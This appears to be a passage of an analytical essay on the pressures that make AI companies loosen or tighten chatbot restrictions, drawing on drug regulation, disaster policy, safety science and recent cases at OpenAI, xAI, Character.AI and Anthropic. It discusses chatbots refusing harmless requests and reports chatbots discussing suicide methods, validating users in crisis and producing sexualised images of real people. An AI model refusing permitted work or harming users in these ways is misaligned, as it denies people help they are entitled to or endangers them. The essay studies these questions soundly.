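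Anthropic left itself free to pause in any of these situations, and it has since done so. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company under competitive pressure can evidently still choose to wait. However, the pause applied to new models, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic would keep an unpopular refusal in a model people already use.

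### Customers who prefer a stricter chatbot

Businesses have the clearest reason to want limits. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about bereavement fares. An airline in that position would gladly accept a chatbot that discusses only flights. Anthropic evidently believes that safety attracts customers, since it advertised Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 as probably the safest model any developer had released.

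But businesses mostly want control over a model's restrictions. A bank can forbid a permissive model to discuss investments, while a crime publisher can allow the same model to describe a murder. Both would be worse off if the provider built in strict limits that they couldn't change. Businesses therefore reward a provider for making restrictions easy to add, and only sometimes for imposing them on everyone.

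Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 is the best-known case of the public rewarding a company for restricting how its AI is used. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February the government told its agencies to stop using Claude, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. That weekend, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

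The ranking shows that many people tried Claude, but not how many left ChatGPT or were still using Claude a month later. The dispute also gave Claude enormous free publicity. OpenAI maintained that its agreement ruled out similar uses, so people who switched may have been judging the companies' characters more than their rules.

Most importantly, the limits applied to the military and did not affect the new users. The US government, the customer that did run into the limits, left. Someone who admires a company for refusing to help build autonomous weapons may still be annoyed when its chatbot won't explain how to pick a lock.

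Customers might also sort themselves, with schools and cautious firms choosing strict chatbots and novelists choosing loose ones. Makers of strict and loose chatbots would then not have to copy each other, and competition would not push restrictions in any single direction. Sorting works well for customers, but it does little to protect a former boss whose name a job applicant puts on a fake reference, because the applicant will choose the loosest chatbot available.

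## Why prevented harms are hard to see

If a chatbot refuses to write a fake job reference, the applicant knows about the refusal, but the former boss whose name he meant to use never finds out. This illustrates the fifth premise in the case for asymmetry, that a company sees a restriction's drawbacks more easily than its benefits.

Critics of drug regulation make much the same observation but conclude the opposite, that invisible victims make regulators too strict. The invisibility of some victims is therefore not enough to support the premise, which also depends on whose victims they are and who is deciding.

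### What a refusal log cannot count

A prevented harm is one that would have happened without the restriction. To count prevented harms, a company would have to compare what happened after each refusal with what would have happened if the model had answered. Nobody can observe the second outcome, which is called the counterfactual.

Companies can easily count refusals, but the count is a poor measure of prevented harm. A refusal prevents harm only if the user would have done harm with the answer and doesn't do it without the answer. Most people who ask how to pick a lock are locked out, curious or writing a story, and answering them would have caused no harm. Some of those who want to break in will find instructions elsewhere and do it anyway.

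Suppose a chatbot refuses 10,000 requests of a certain kind in a month. Each harm would cause $10,000 of damage, and refusing a harmless user costs that user $5 in wasted time. Half of the people who would do harm find the answer elsewhere and do it anyway. The table shows two guesses about how many requests would have ended in harm.

| | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the log | 10,000 | 10,000 |
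| Requests that would have ended in harm if answered | 2 | 200 |
| Harms that happen anyway | 1 | 100 |
| Harms prevented | 1 | 100 |
| Damage prevented | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cost to harmless users | $49,990 | $49,000 |

If the first guess is right, the restriction's burden on users is five times the harm it prevents, and the company should lift it. If the second is right, the harm it prevents is about twenty times the burden. The log is the same in both cases. The burden and the prevented harm are equal when about one request in 1,000 would have ended in harm. Employees can't tell from reading the requests whether the actual rate is above or below that, because a thief and a grieving daughter may type the same question about a locked phone.

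The log also misses people who never asked because they expected a refusal, so it can undercount prevented harms. And some refusals cause harm. Someone who asks about the safe dose of a party drug and gets no answer may take a stranger's guess from a forum instead. The company would have to subtract the harms its refusals caused from the harms they prevented, and it can't see either kind.

A company could estimate how much harm a restriction prevents by lifting it for a random group of users and comparing them with users who still have it, but a test for rare harms can require tens of millions of people. The company would also have to learn of harms that happen long after the conversation ends.

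### Safety as a non-event

People who study accidents in aviation and heavy industry described this problem decades ago. The organisational theorist Karl Weick, whose *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987) used examples from air traffic control and NASA, called reliability a "dynamic non-event". The psychologist James Reason explains the phrase in *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*. Reliability is dynamic because operators constantly make small adjustments to keep a process within safe limits, and it is a non-event because safe outcomes attract little or no attention.

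When an air traffic controller spots two planes on conflicting paths and turns one aside, the passengers experience an ordinary flight. Similarly, the staff who maintain a chatbot's filter may retune it every week as users find ways around it. If they do this well, executives see an uneventful year and may wonder why the filter is there.

In an earlier paper, *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), Reason gave two explanations for why organisations that want both production and safety tend to choose production when the two conflict. First, money spent on production has fairly predictable results, whereas accidents depend heavily on chance. Second, managers get quick, clear feedback on production, and good news encourages them to do more of the same. Feedback about safety is mostly bad news, arrives irregularly and is "often deceptive".

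An accident record can make a risky decision look safe or a safe one look risky. Suppose a guard on a machine keeps the chance of a serious accident at 2% a year, and removing it raises the chance to 10%. A manager who removes the guard still has a 59% chance of going five years without an accident, while a manager who keeps it has about a 10% chance of at least one accident in those five years. Someone who compared the two managers by their accident records would therefore often promote the wrong one.

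Reason drew on disasters such as the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open while its crew was under strong pressure to keep to a tight schedule. Disasters can't show how often organisations put safety first when they didn't need to, since those decisions don't lead to public inquiries. But the point about feedback doesn't depend on the disasters, and it probably applies more strongly to chatbots, because a ferry company finds out when its ship sinks, while a chatbot company usually won't hear about a fraud that one of its answers made possible.

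The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described a related problem in public health, which he called the prevention paradox. A measure that greatly benefits a population may offer very little to each person who takes part. This happens because many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. In data Rose used, mothers under 30 had a 0.7 in 1,000 chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome, compared with 13.1 in 1,000 for mothers aged 40 to 44. But the younger mothers had 78% of all babies, so they had about half of the babies with Down's syndrome.

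Suppose a chatbot stops giving a million users detailed plans for long fasts, and this saves 100 of them from serious illness. The other 999,900 lose an answer they wanted and gain nothing. The 100 don't know who they are, so they are just as likely to be annoyed. Rose noticed that doctors who work in prevention have few grateful patients, and a company that adds this kind of restriction should expect the same of its users.

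Rose also knew that prevention can do harm that is equally hard to see. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved. Fatal complications occurred in only about 1 in 1,000 patients a year, so a doctor prescribing the drug usually wouldn't have noticed them, and wouldn't have seen the heart attacks it prevented either.

### Disaster relief and disaster preparedness

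Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward prevention. They matched county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with federal spending in the three years before each election. The spending included relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings.

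Relief spending won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person raised the party's share of a county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points, and overall the party gained one vote for about every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. The estimate was slightly negative, but that could easily have been chance.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These are averages for past projects, and the next project might prevent less if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones. Still, between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

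Voters may fail to reward preparedness spending because they can't see how bad a flood would have been without the levee. Healy and Malhotra mention this explanation but didn't test it separately. They found that voters rewarded only the relief that went directly to individuals. Relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris, won no votes, although people could see that the debris was gone. Voters may therefore be responding to receiving money rather than to visible results. We can't tell from this study which explanation is right, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals.

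Two other examples from the same paper suggest that people do support prevention when the danger is recent or the precaution is easy to see. After the attacks of September 2001, the government invested heavily in airport security, which every passenger sees. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 30% of residents put repairing the levees and other flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters ranked hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, so the real decline may have been smaller.

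*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also favoured hypothetical candidates who spent more on prevention. Survey answers commit respondents to nothing, but ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other ballot measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may want prevention but not know which politicians provided it, because news coverage follows disasters. If they are right, low visibility hinders prevention more than a lack of public support does.

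Chatbot users have less reason than voters to reward prevention. A levee protects the voter's own house and adds very little to their taxes, whereas a refusal inconveniences the user and often protects a stranger. But a vote is also a cruder signal than a user's reaction to a single refusal. Someone choosing a president has to weigh disaster policy against everything else, so they could value their levee without it changing their vote.

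Managers are more like the officials who set the disaster budget. They have experts and data, so they don't have to rely on what the public notices, but they have to justify their decisions to someone. A manager who loosens a restriction can point to a rise in the daily return rate, while one who keeps it can only claim that something bad didn't happen. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators underestimate how much their constituents care about prevention, and a manager who mostly hears from people who resent refusals could make the same mistake. The American election results therefore make the premise more plausible, but they don't show how strong the effect is inside a company.

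### Why drug regulators may be too cautious

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new drug. It can err by approving a harmful drug or by withholding a beneficial one.

Suppose a new heart drug would save 1,000 lives a year and kill 50 people through a side effect. If the FDA approves it, the 50 victims can be identified, and their families and doctors report what happened. Journalists may ask why the agency approved it. If the FDA spends another year on tests, 1,000 people die of heart disease, and almost none of their families know that a drug could have saved them. An official who wants to avoid blame will order the tests, even though the delay causes a net 950 deaths. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls the victims of such delays an "invisible graveyard".

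The two mistakes also differ in how easily people discover them. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* points out that approving a harmful drug is a self-correcting error, since injuries reveal the problem. Withholding a good drug isn't, because nobody takes it, so nobody learns what it would have done.

There is some evidence that regulators are blamed more for approving harmful drugs than for delaying useful ones. Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard* reports that Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the FDA, could not find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count. The 1976 swine flu vaccine is an example of a visible mistake. It prevented influenza, but NCPA's *FDA Interest vs Public Interest* attributes 532 cases of paralysis to it, 32 of them fatal. Delays have rarely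 attracted such attention, though Pandolfi estimates that about 30,000 Americans may have died because the United States approved beta blockers, a class of heart drug, three years later than Britain.

Much of this case comes from free-market groups that want less regulation, and the figure for beta blockers depends on an estimate of how many patients would have received the drugs and benefited. But the academic economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) reach a similar conclusion in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*. They argue that the FDA gives far too much weight to harms it causes by acting compared with harms it causes by failing to act, and that its desire to avoid blame makes this worse.

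Other evidence suggests that the FDA isn't uniformly too strict. In 2015, Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo calculated what risk of approving an ineffective drug would be best for patients with different diseases. The usual standard is 2.5%. They found that 27.9% would be better for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but that the best figure for prostate cancer was 1.2%, so the usual standard was too lenient for that disease. A commenter at Econlib raises a related objection, that the FDA has for years approved diabetes drugs because they improve a measure of blood sugar, without proof that this measure reliably predicts patients' health.

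Victims of delay can also make themselves visible. In 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They knew that they were dying, which drugs they wanted, and that the FDA was delaying access. In 1992, the FDA created accelerated approval, which allows it to approve drugs for serious diseases based on early signs of benefit. The argument that the FDA is too cautious is therefore strongest when patients don't know that a delayed drug could help them.

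### How a chatbot company differs from a drug regulator

A chatbot user who is refused knows that something was withheld, and so is more like the AIDS activists than like a heart patient who has never heard of beta blockers. This is one of four differences between the two cases.

| | New drugs | Chatbot restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A public agency that Congress can question | The company that runs the chatbot |
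| Who earns the revenue | The drug maker | The same company |
| Whether people know what they were denied | Often not | Usually, if the chatbot refuses openly |
| How easily people can trace harm to the decision | Fairly easily, if the injury is unusual | Easily if a chat log survives, hardly at all if the victim is a stranger |

FDA officials take the blame for a harmful drug and earn nothing from its sales, so caution is the safer choice for them. A chatbot company is more like a drug maker that approves its own drugs. It gains when people use the product, so it has a reason that a regulator lacks to look for the benefits of allowing a request. But it can also suffer when something goes wrong, and a visible tragedy may make it behave much more like the FDA.

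Chatbot users also see when they are refused and can click thumbs-down, whereas patients can't complain about a drug still in testing that nobody has mentioned to them. In Reason's terms, refusals give a company quick and fairly clear feedback. This reverses the argument about self-correction, because complaints can lead the company to fix an unnecessary refusal, while a harmful answer may satisfy the user and draw no complaint.

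How visible a harm is depends on whether anyone can trace it to its cause. After the swine flu vaccinations, doctors could connect a rare form of paralysis with a recent injection, but the victim of a scam letter can rarely tell whether a chatbot helped write it. When someone dies after talking to a chatbot, the chat log can make the death easier to trace than a drug's side effect because it records the chatbot's replies, but it doesn't prove that the conversations caused the death.

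### When invisibility favours loosening

A company can learn from a complaint that a refusal annoyed someone, but not how much harm the refusal did. Suppose a man with a tight chest asks a chatbot whether he should worry, and it declines to discuss symptoms. He goes to bed and dies of a heart attack. His family attributes his death only to the heart attack, and the company's log shows one more refusal among thousands. The benefit he lost is as invisible as any prevented harm, so the company may count the refusal as a minor annoyance and be too slow to remove the restriction.

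Effects that are hard to see can therefore push a company toward either looser or tighter restrictions. They favour loosening when users know the chatbot has refused them and can tell the company, while people harmed by an answer can't trace the harm back to it. The company must also gain from extra use, expect to pay for little of the harm, and have no estimate of prevented harm that it trusts enough to weigh against the complaints. Help with writing persuasive letters to strangers meets all of these conditions. A refusal irritates the user immediately, but the victim of a scam letter never learns that a chatbot helped write it.

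Pressure can favor restriction when users don't notice the restriction but the harm would be easy to see. A chatbot might answer questions about medicines but leave out the most useful details without saying so. Users who don't know anything is missing won't complain, whereas an overdose that followed a detailed answer could lead to a court case with the chat log as evidence. The company then has reason to leave out too much, especially since Zheng and colleagues found that people mind partial answers much less than flat refusals.

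How a company restricts its chatbot may thus matter as much as how much it restricts. If companies keep replacing refusals with quiet omissions, a shift Dai and colleagues noticed in newer models, users will have fewer refusals to complain about. The fifth premise will then weaken, even if the chatbots are no more helpful.

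## Pressures that make companies tighten restrictions

News coverage, lawsuits, regulators and managers who fear blame all push AI companies to tighten restrictions, as do the staff, investors and other businesses the companies depend on. A death that people link to a chatbot can stay in the news for weeks, whereas a prevented harm leaves nothing to report. In March 2026 some of these pressures helped stop OpenAI from allowing erotica in ChatGPT, even though users wanted it and a rival already offered something similar.

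### How one case becomes a public demand

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this habit can spread a belief through a society. A striking event makes people talk about a risk. This makes the risk easier to recall, so it seems more plausible, and more people talk about it. Some join in because they know little and assume the others know more. Others have doubts but keep quiet because they don't want to look callous.

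Suppose ten head teachers are deciding whether to ban a chatbot. The first bans it after a pupil comes to harm. The second will ban it once one other school has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten schools ban it. If the second head had waited for two other schools instead of one, only the first school would have banned it. The harm is the same in both cases, so the number of bans doesn't reliably indicate how risky the chatbot is.

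Kuran and Sunstein call activists, officials and companies that try to start such cascades "availability entrepreneurs". They think these campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, but can also produce lasting false beliefs and wasteful laws. They consider the reaction to Love Canal a costly error, whereas Wilson and his co-authors treated it as a moment when the unorganised public finally won. A cascade about chatbots could likewise fix a real problem or leave behind a restriction that does more harm than good.

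OpenAI's reminder to take a break shows that reports of harm to individual users can lead a company to add a restriction when statistics have not. After OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied heavy users, the company's safety researchers suggested reminding people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues considered the study too small and loosely designed, and that the company acted on the idea only months later, after some users were reported to have been severely harmed.

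### Why a manager may prefer the stricter option

*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. News coverage probably adds to this imbalance. *News, Politics, and Negativity* (Soroka and McAdams, 2015) reports an experiment that measured viewers' physical reactions to real news stories and found that negative stories produced stronger and longer-lasting reactions than positive ones.

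The same motive can make a manager stricter than the company's own interests require. Suppose a looser filter would earn a company $5 million a year, with a 1 in 100 chance of a scandal that costs it $100 million. The expected cost is $1 million, so loosening the filter would gain the company $4 million on average. The manager would get a $20,000 bonus for the extra growth, but would lose a job worth $3 million to them if the scandal happened. Their expected loss of $30,000 is larger than the bonus, so they keep the stricter filter. A manager who expects to change jobs before any scandal breaks would loosen the filter and take the bonus.

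Tightening a restriction is only one way to avoid blame. Weaver's list of strategies also includes passing the buck, and some safety features let companies do this to a degree. Parental controls, for example, protect a teenager only if a parent sets them up, and the company can cite them when asked what it did.

### OpenAI's plan to allow erotica

Most of the pressures to loosen restrictions were present when OpenAI decided to allow erotica. *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a Georgetown University analyst thought the company had seen strong demand from users. xAI had already given Grok a sexualised companion character. *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Altman suggested erotica would increase growth and revenue. OpenAI had also relaxed the Model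 Spec's rules on sexual content in February 2025.

Altman announced "erotica for verified adults" on 14 October 2025 and planned to introduce it that December. In December an executive moved the date to the first quarter of 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*, OpenAI postponed it again in early March without setting a new date, saying it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users. Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

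Journalists have reported several reasons for the reversal, and they carry different weight.

OpenAI announced an eight-member council on well-being and AI hours before Altman's post. In January 2026 the council unanimously warned that erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access it. One member feared that OpenAI would create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had told the council that it intended to go ahead anyway, so the advice alone was evidently not enough to stop it.

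Altman's post had surprised OpenAI's staff, some of whom questioned whether the feature fit the company's mission. One senior employee left over it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. Engineers also had trouble building it. They had trained the models to avoid sexual content, and when they added such content to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out.

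OpenAI's system for predicting users' ages at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults, an error rate the company considered normal for the industry. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported that around 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT each week, so about 12 million of them could have had access to erotica, though many would not have looked for it. OpenAI could have avoided most of these errors by requiring an identity document from everyone who wanted erotica, but that would have deterred some of the adults the feature was meant to attract.

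Investors doubted that the erotic ChatGPT feature was worth the damage to OpenAI's reputation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), some saw only a "relatively small upside". The recent scandal over Grok's sexual images of real people had made them more nervous. OpenAI was also turning towards coding assistants and other work tools, and it closed its video app, Sora, the same week it shelved the feature.

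The timing suggests that the commercial reasons were decisive. OpenAI knew about the advisers' objections in January and still planned to launch the feature, then dropped it the same week it dropped another consumer product. But investors considered erotica risky partly because of the danger to children and the lawsuits OpenAI already faced. Without those risks, the revenue might have been worth pursuing.

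The case shows that companies sometimes keep a restriction despite demand, competition and the prospect of growth. It is weaker evidence that they will remove an existing function, because OpenAI only cancelled a loosening it had promised. Users didn't lose erotic conversations they were used to having, so the decision didn't cause the kind of grief that followed Replika's change.

OpenAI was also unusually exposed because it was large and famous. Smaller companies with less to lose continued to sell erotic chatbots. Nolan cites the investment firm Ark Invest's estimate that adult AI platforms took 14.5% of a market once dominated by OnlyFans, up from 1.5% a year earlier. Investor pressure may therefore restrain the best-known chatbots while their users go elsewhere.

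### Payment companies and app stores

An AI company also depends on businesses that can refuse to serve it. Civitai, a website where people share AI image generators and their output, tightened its rules on extreme sexual content in April 2025 to satisfy payment companies. In May its card processor stopped serving it anyway, and Civitai banned content depicting real people the same month.

Payment companies have reason to be stricter than the sites they serve because, like the FDA, they share the blame for a harm but get little of the benefit. Suppose a card processor keeps 3% of a site's $10 million in yearly sales, which is $300,000. If it expects serving the site to cost it $500,000 in fines and bad publicity, it will drop the site, even if the site could easily absorb such a loss.

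App stores have similar power. In January 2026, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores until xAI dealt with the sexual images. Removal would have cut off new users on almost every phone, but the apps stayed available. The power of app stores and payment companies is hard to measure because an AI company may quietly tighten its rules to avoid a confrontation.

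### Three companies that tightened their restrictions

| Change | Likely trigger | Time it took | Who lost access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok stops editing real people into revealing clothes | Sexual images spread on X, late December 2025 | About three weeks | Everyone |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat | A mother's lawsuit, October 2024 | 13 months | Under-18s |
| ChatGPT gets parental controls | The Raine family's lawsuit, August 2025 | Five weeks | Teenagers whose parents use the controls |
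| ChatGPT gets a stricter version for teenagers | The same lawsuit | 12 months | Under-18s |
| ChatGPT gives less detail about past mass attacks | Scrutiny after a shooting in Canada, February 2026 | At least eight months | Everyone |

These triggers are inferences from timing, except where a company acknowledged the reason.

Grok changed fastest because the harm was public. Users of X asked it to edit photographs so that women, and sometimes children, appeared nearly naked, and it posted the results publicly, where victims and journalists could see them. On 9 January, xAI limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. A spokesman for the British prime minister objected that this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On 14 January, X extended the limits to all users,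 including subscribers. But reporters were still getting sexualised images of real people from Grok weeks later.

Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions, moved much more slowly. Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, and it first responded with milder measures, such as a separate model for teenagers. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. In September the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked Character.AI, OpenAI and five other companies how their chatbots affected children.

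On 29 October, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, though they could still make videos and stories. Two senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors the day before, but the company must have started planning the change earlier. It estimated that minors were less than 10% of its users, so it risked losing far fewer users than it would have by banning adults.

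OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's rules for teenagers in stages. On 29 September 2025, it introduced controls that let parents limit answers about sexuality, dieting and risky activities, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?*. In December, it added rules for under-18s to the Model Spec, forbidding immersive romantic roleplay and advice on hiding unsafe behaviour from parents. CDO Magazine notes that these rules apply even when a user calls a request fictional or educational.

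Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, reports that OpenAI first began trying to enrol teenagers automatically in a stricter version of ChatGPT on 18 August 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that the child-safety group Common Sense Media tested this version in October and found that its safeguards did not work as promised. A company can therefore relieve some of the pressure by announcing a restriction that only partly works, at least until someone tests it.

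According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, OpenAI announced limits on 30 October on practical information about weapons and security systems for teenagers, even when a question looks harmless. For users of any age, ChatGPT would stop reconstructing past mass attacks or comparing their death tolls in detail. It could end conversations with users who seemed fixated on violence, and OpenAI might suspend their accounts if this kept happening.

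Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) links the change to growing scrutiny of how AI companies protect young users and detect threats. Much of that scrutiny followed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier but had not told the police. By April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described the company's criteria for contacting the police as flexible enough to cover users who never state a target, means and time. OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals between July and September.

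OpenAI is restricting details about past attacks even when people can find them elsewhere online. Withholding public information may prevent few attacks, and historians and novelists will lose some useful answers. But the company would find it very hard to defend a chat log in which ChatGPT had explained an earlier shooting step by step to someone who later carried out an attack. A company trying to avoid blame would be expected to adopt a restriction like this, although the restriction might also stop a few people who act on impulse.

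### Where the lawsuits stand

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the cases ended without a verdict on whether the chatbots had caused any of the deaths, so other companies can't learn from them how much they would likely have to pay over such a death. Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month.

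OpenAI's cases have gone on longer. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with their son more than 200 times before he died in April 2025. OpenAI denied responsibility in November and argued that he had misused the product. By late March 2026, the company faced at least eight lawsuits over deaths and had told investors they were among the main risks to its business, according to The Next Web. One concerns Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old. His family says ChatGPT turned from a friend into a "frighteningly effective suicide coach", according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

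A few families have therefore had far more influence than their numbers would suggest, as one would expect once a risk spread thinly across many people has caused a few very large losses. But a lawsuit can take years, and a company may respond with the cheapest change that improves its position in court.

### Whether tightening falls mainly on minors

If companies mostly tighten restrictions on people with little money or influence, the pressure to loosen restrictions for everyone else could continue almost unopposed. Character.AI's ban and ChatGPT's teenage version fit this pattern, as does Altman's October 2025 promise to put safety ahead of freedom for teenagers while giving adults more freedom. He had acknowledged a month earlier that these principles conflict, according to Dataconomy. Age checks let a company answer critics by restricting one group while satisfying paying users with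 looser rules.

Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, takes this argument furthest. ChatGPT's teenage version is not allowed to suggest that it is conscious or has feelings for the user, and it blocks romantic conversations. Elgan reasons that OpenAI knows these behaviors cause unhealthy attachment and allows them for adults because attachment is profitable. Profit may well be part of the explanation, but many adults want such conversations and are entitled to choose them, as the Keep4o campaigners would insist. Elgan also concedes that the adult version deflects conversations about suicide and that the teenage version is only slightly stricter about them.

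Minors are also a stronger group than the argument assumes. Their advocates are powerful, which may be why companies restrict teenagers. OpenAI has made many answers stricter for teenagers, but it has commercial reasons to keep them as users and still serves them. In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, OpenAI argues that teenagers who had to wait until adulthood to use AI would be badly prepared for the future.

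Several changes don't fit the pattern because they applied to adults too. xAI's limits on Grok covered paying subscribers, and OpenAI's limits on past attacks apply to everyone. Both protect third parties, who are no safer when the user is an adult. Exempting adults makes more sense when the user is the one at risk.

But OpenAI has also restricted ChatGPT to protect adults from harming themselves. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises New York Times reporting on nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalised and three of whom died. OpenAI then made its default model less validating for all users. 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary* reports that Altman conceded that this caution about mental health had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems.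 He gave this as a reason to relax the restrictions, so some limits on adults may last only until the company believes it can target them more narrowly.

Tightening restrictions to protect minors is easiest when a company can tell minors from adults. When it can't, adults sometimes lose access too. An adult whom OpenAI's system mistakes for a teenager gets the stricter version until they prove their age. OpenAI also shelved erotica for all adults, partly because it couldn't reliably keep children out.

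### Governments that push both ways

Outside pressure can also make chatbots less strict. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. One of its complaints was that a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A company that wanted government contracts therefore had a reason to remove that kind of refusal. The order covers only what agencies buy, but a company may find it simpler to change a model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for the government.

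The order doesn't clearly favour permissiveness either. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A chatbot could comply by answering more political questions or by giving its own opinion less often.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 was a much clearer case of a government pushing for looser restrictions, since Anthropic lost federal business for refusing to drop two limits on military use. On 12 June the same government pushed for tighter restrictions when the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what technology may go to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Anthropic could not offer either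 model again until 1 July, so for 19 days its customers could not use them even for harmless purposes.

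## Whether loosening is more likely than tightening

Export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in a single step. Pressure to loosen restrictions usually works more slowly, through complaints, thumbs-down clicks and cancelled subscriptions. To tell which way restrictions are moving overall, we have to weigh rare large changes against frequent small ones.

### Slow drift and sudden jumps

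Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on decades of research into industrial accidents to explain how organisations drift toward disaster without anyone choosing a dangerous course. He pictured an organisation as moving within three limits: bankruptcy, an unbearable workload for staff, and unsafe work. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort, and both pressures tend to move the organisation toward the safety limit.

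The movement is gradual because people constantly make small changes to how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of molecules in a gas. They keep the changes that save money or time. Before the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, for example, people in different departments had separately allowed too many passengers aboard and put the crew under time pressure. Each was trying to be efficient in their own part of the business, and none of them could see how the decisions combined.

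Backup protections can hide this drift. Suppose a company trains its chatbot not to help stalkers find someone's home address, and runs a filter that blocks such answers. One team relaxes the filter because it rarely catches anything, and nothing bad happens, because the model still refuses. A year later another team retrains the model to refuse less, trusting the filter to stop the worst requests. Rasmussen expected layered defences to decay like this wherever the pressure to save money dominates. Safety campaigns can push the other way, but he thought they work only while they continue.

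Like Reason, Rasmussen drew on disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, so his evidence omits organisations that stopped well short of the limit. A chatbot that starts far too cautious could also drift for years before it put anyone in danger.

The economic historian Robert Higgs saw almost the opposite pattern in American government. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that government control over the economy jumped during the world wars and the Great Depression and then shrank, but never to where it would have been without the crisis, a pattern called the ratchet effect. For example, New York City's rent controls date from the Second World War, according to Econlib. Higgs thought controls persist partly because laws and agencies outlast the crisis that produced them, and partly because people who have lived with wider government powers come to accept them.

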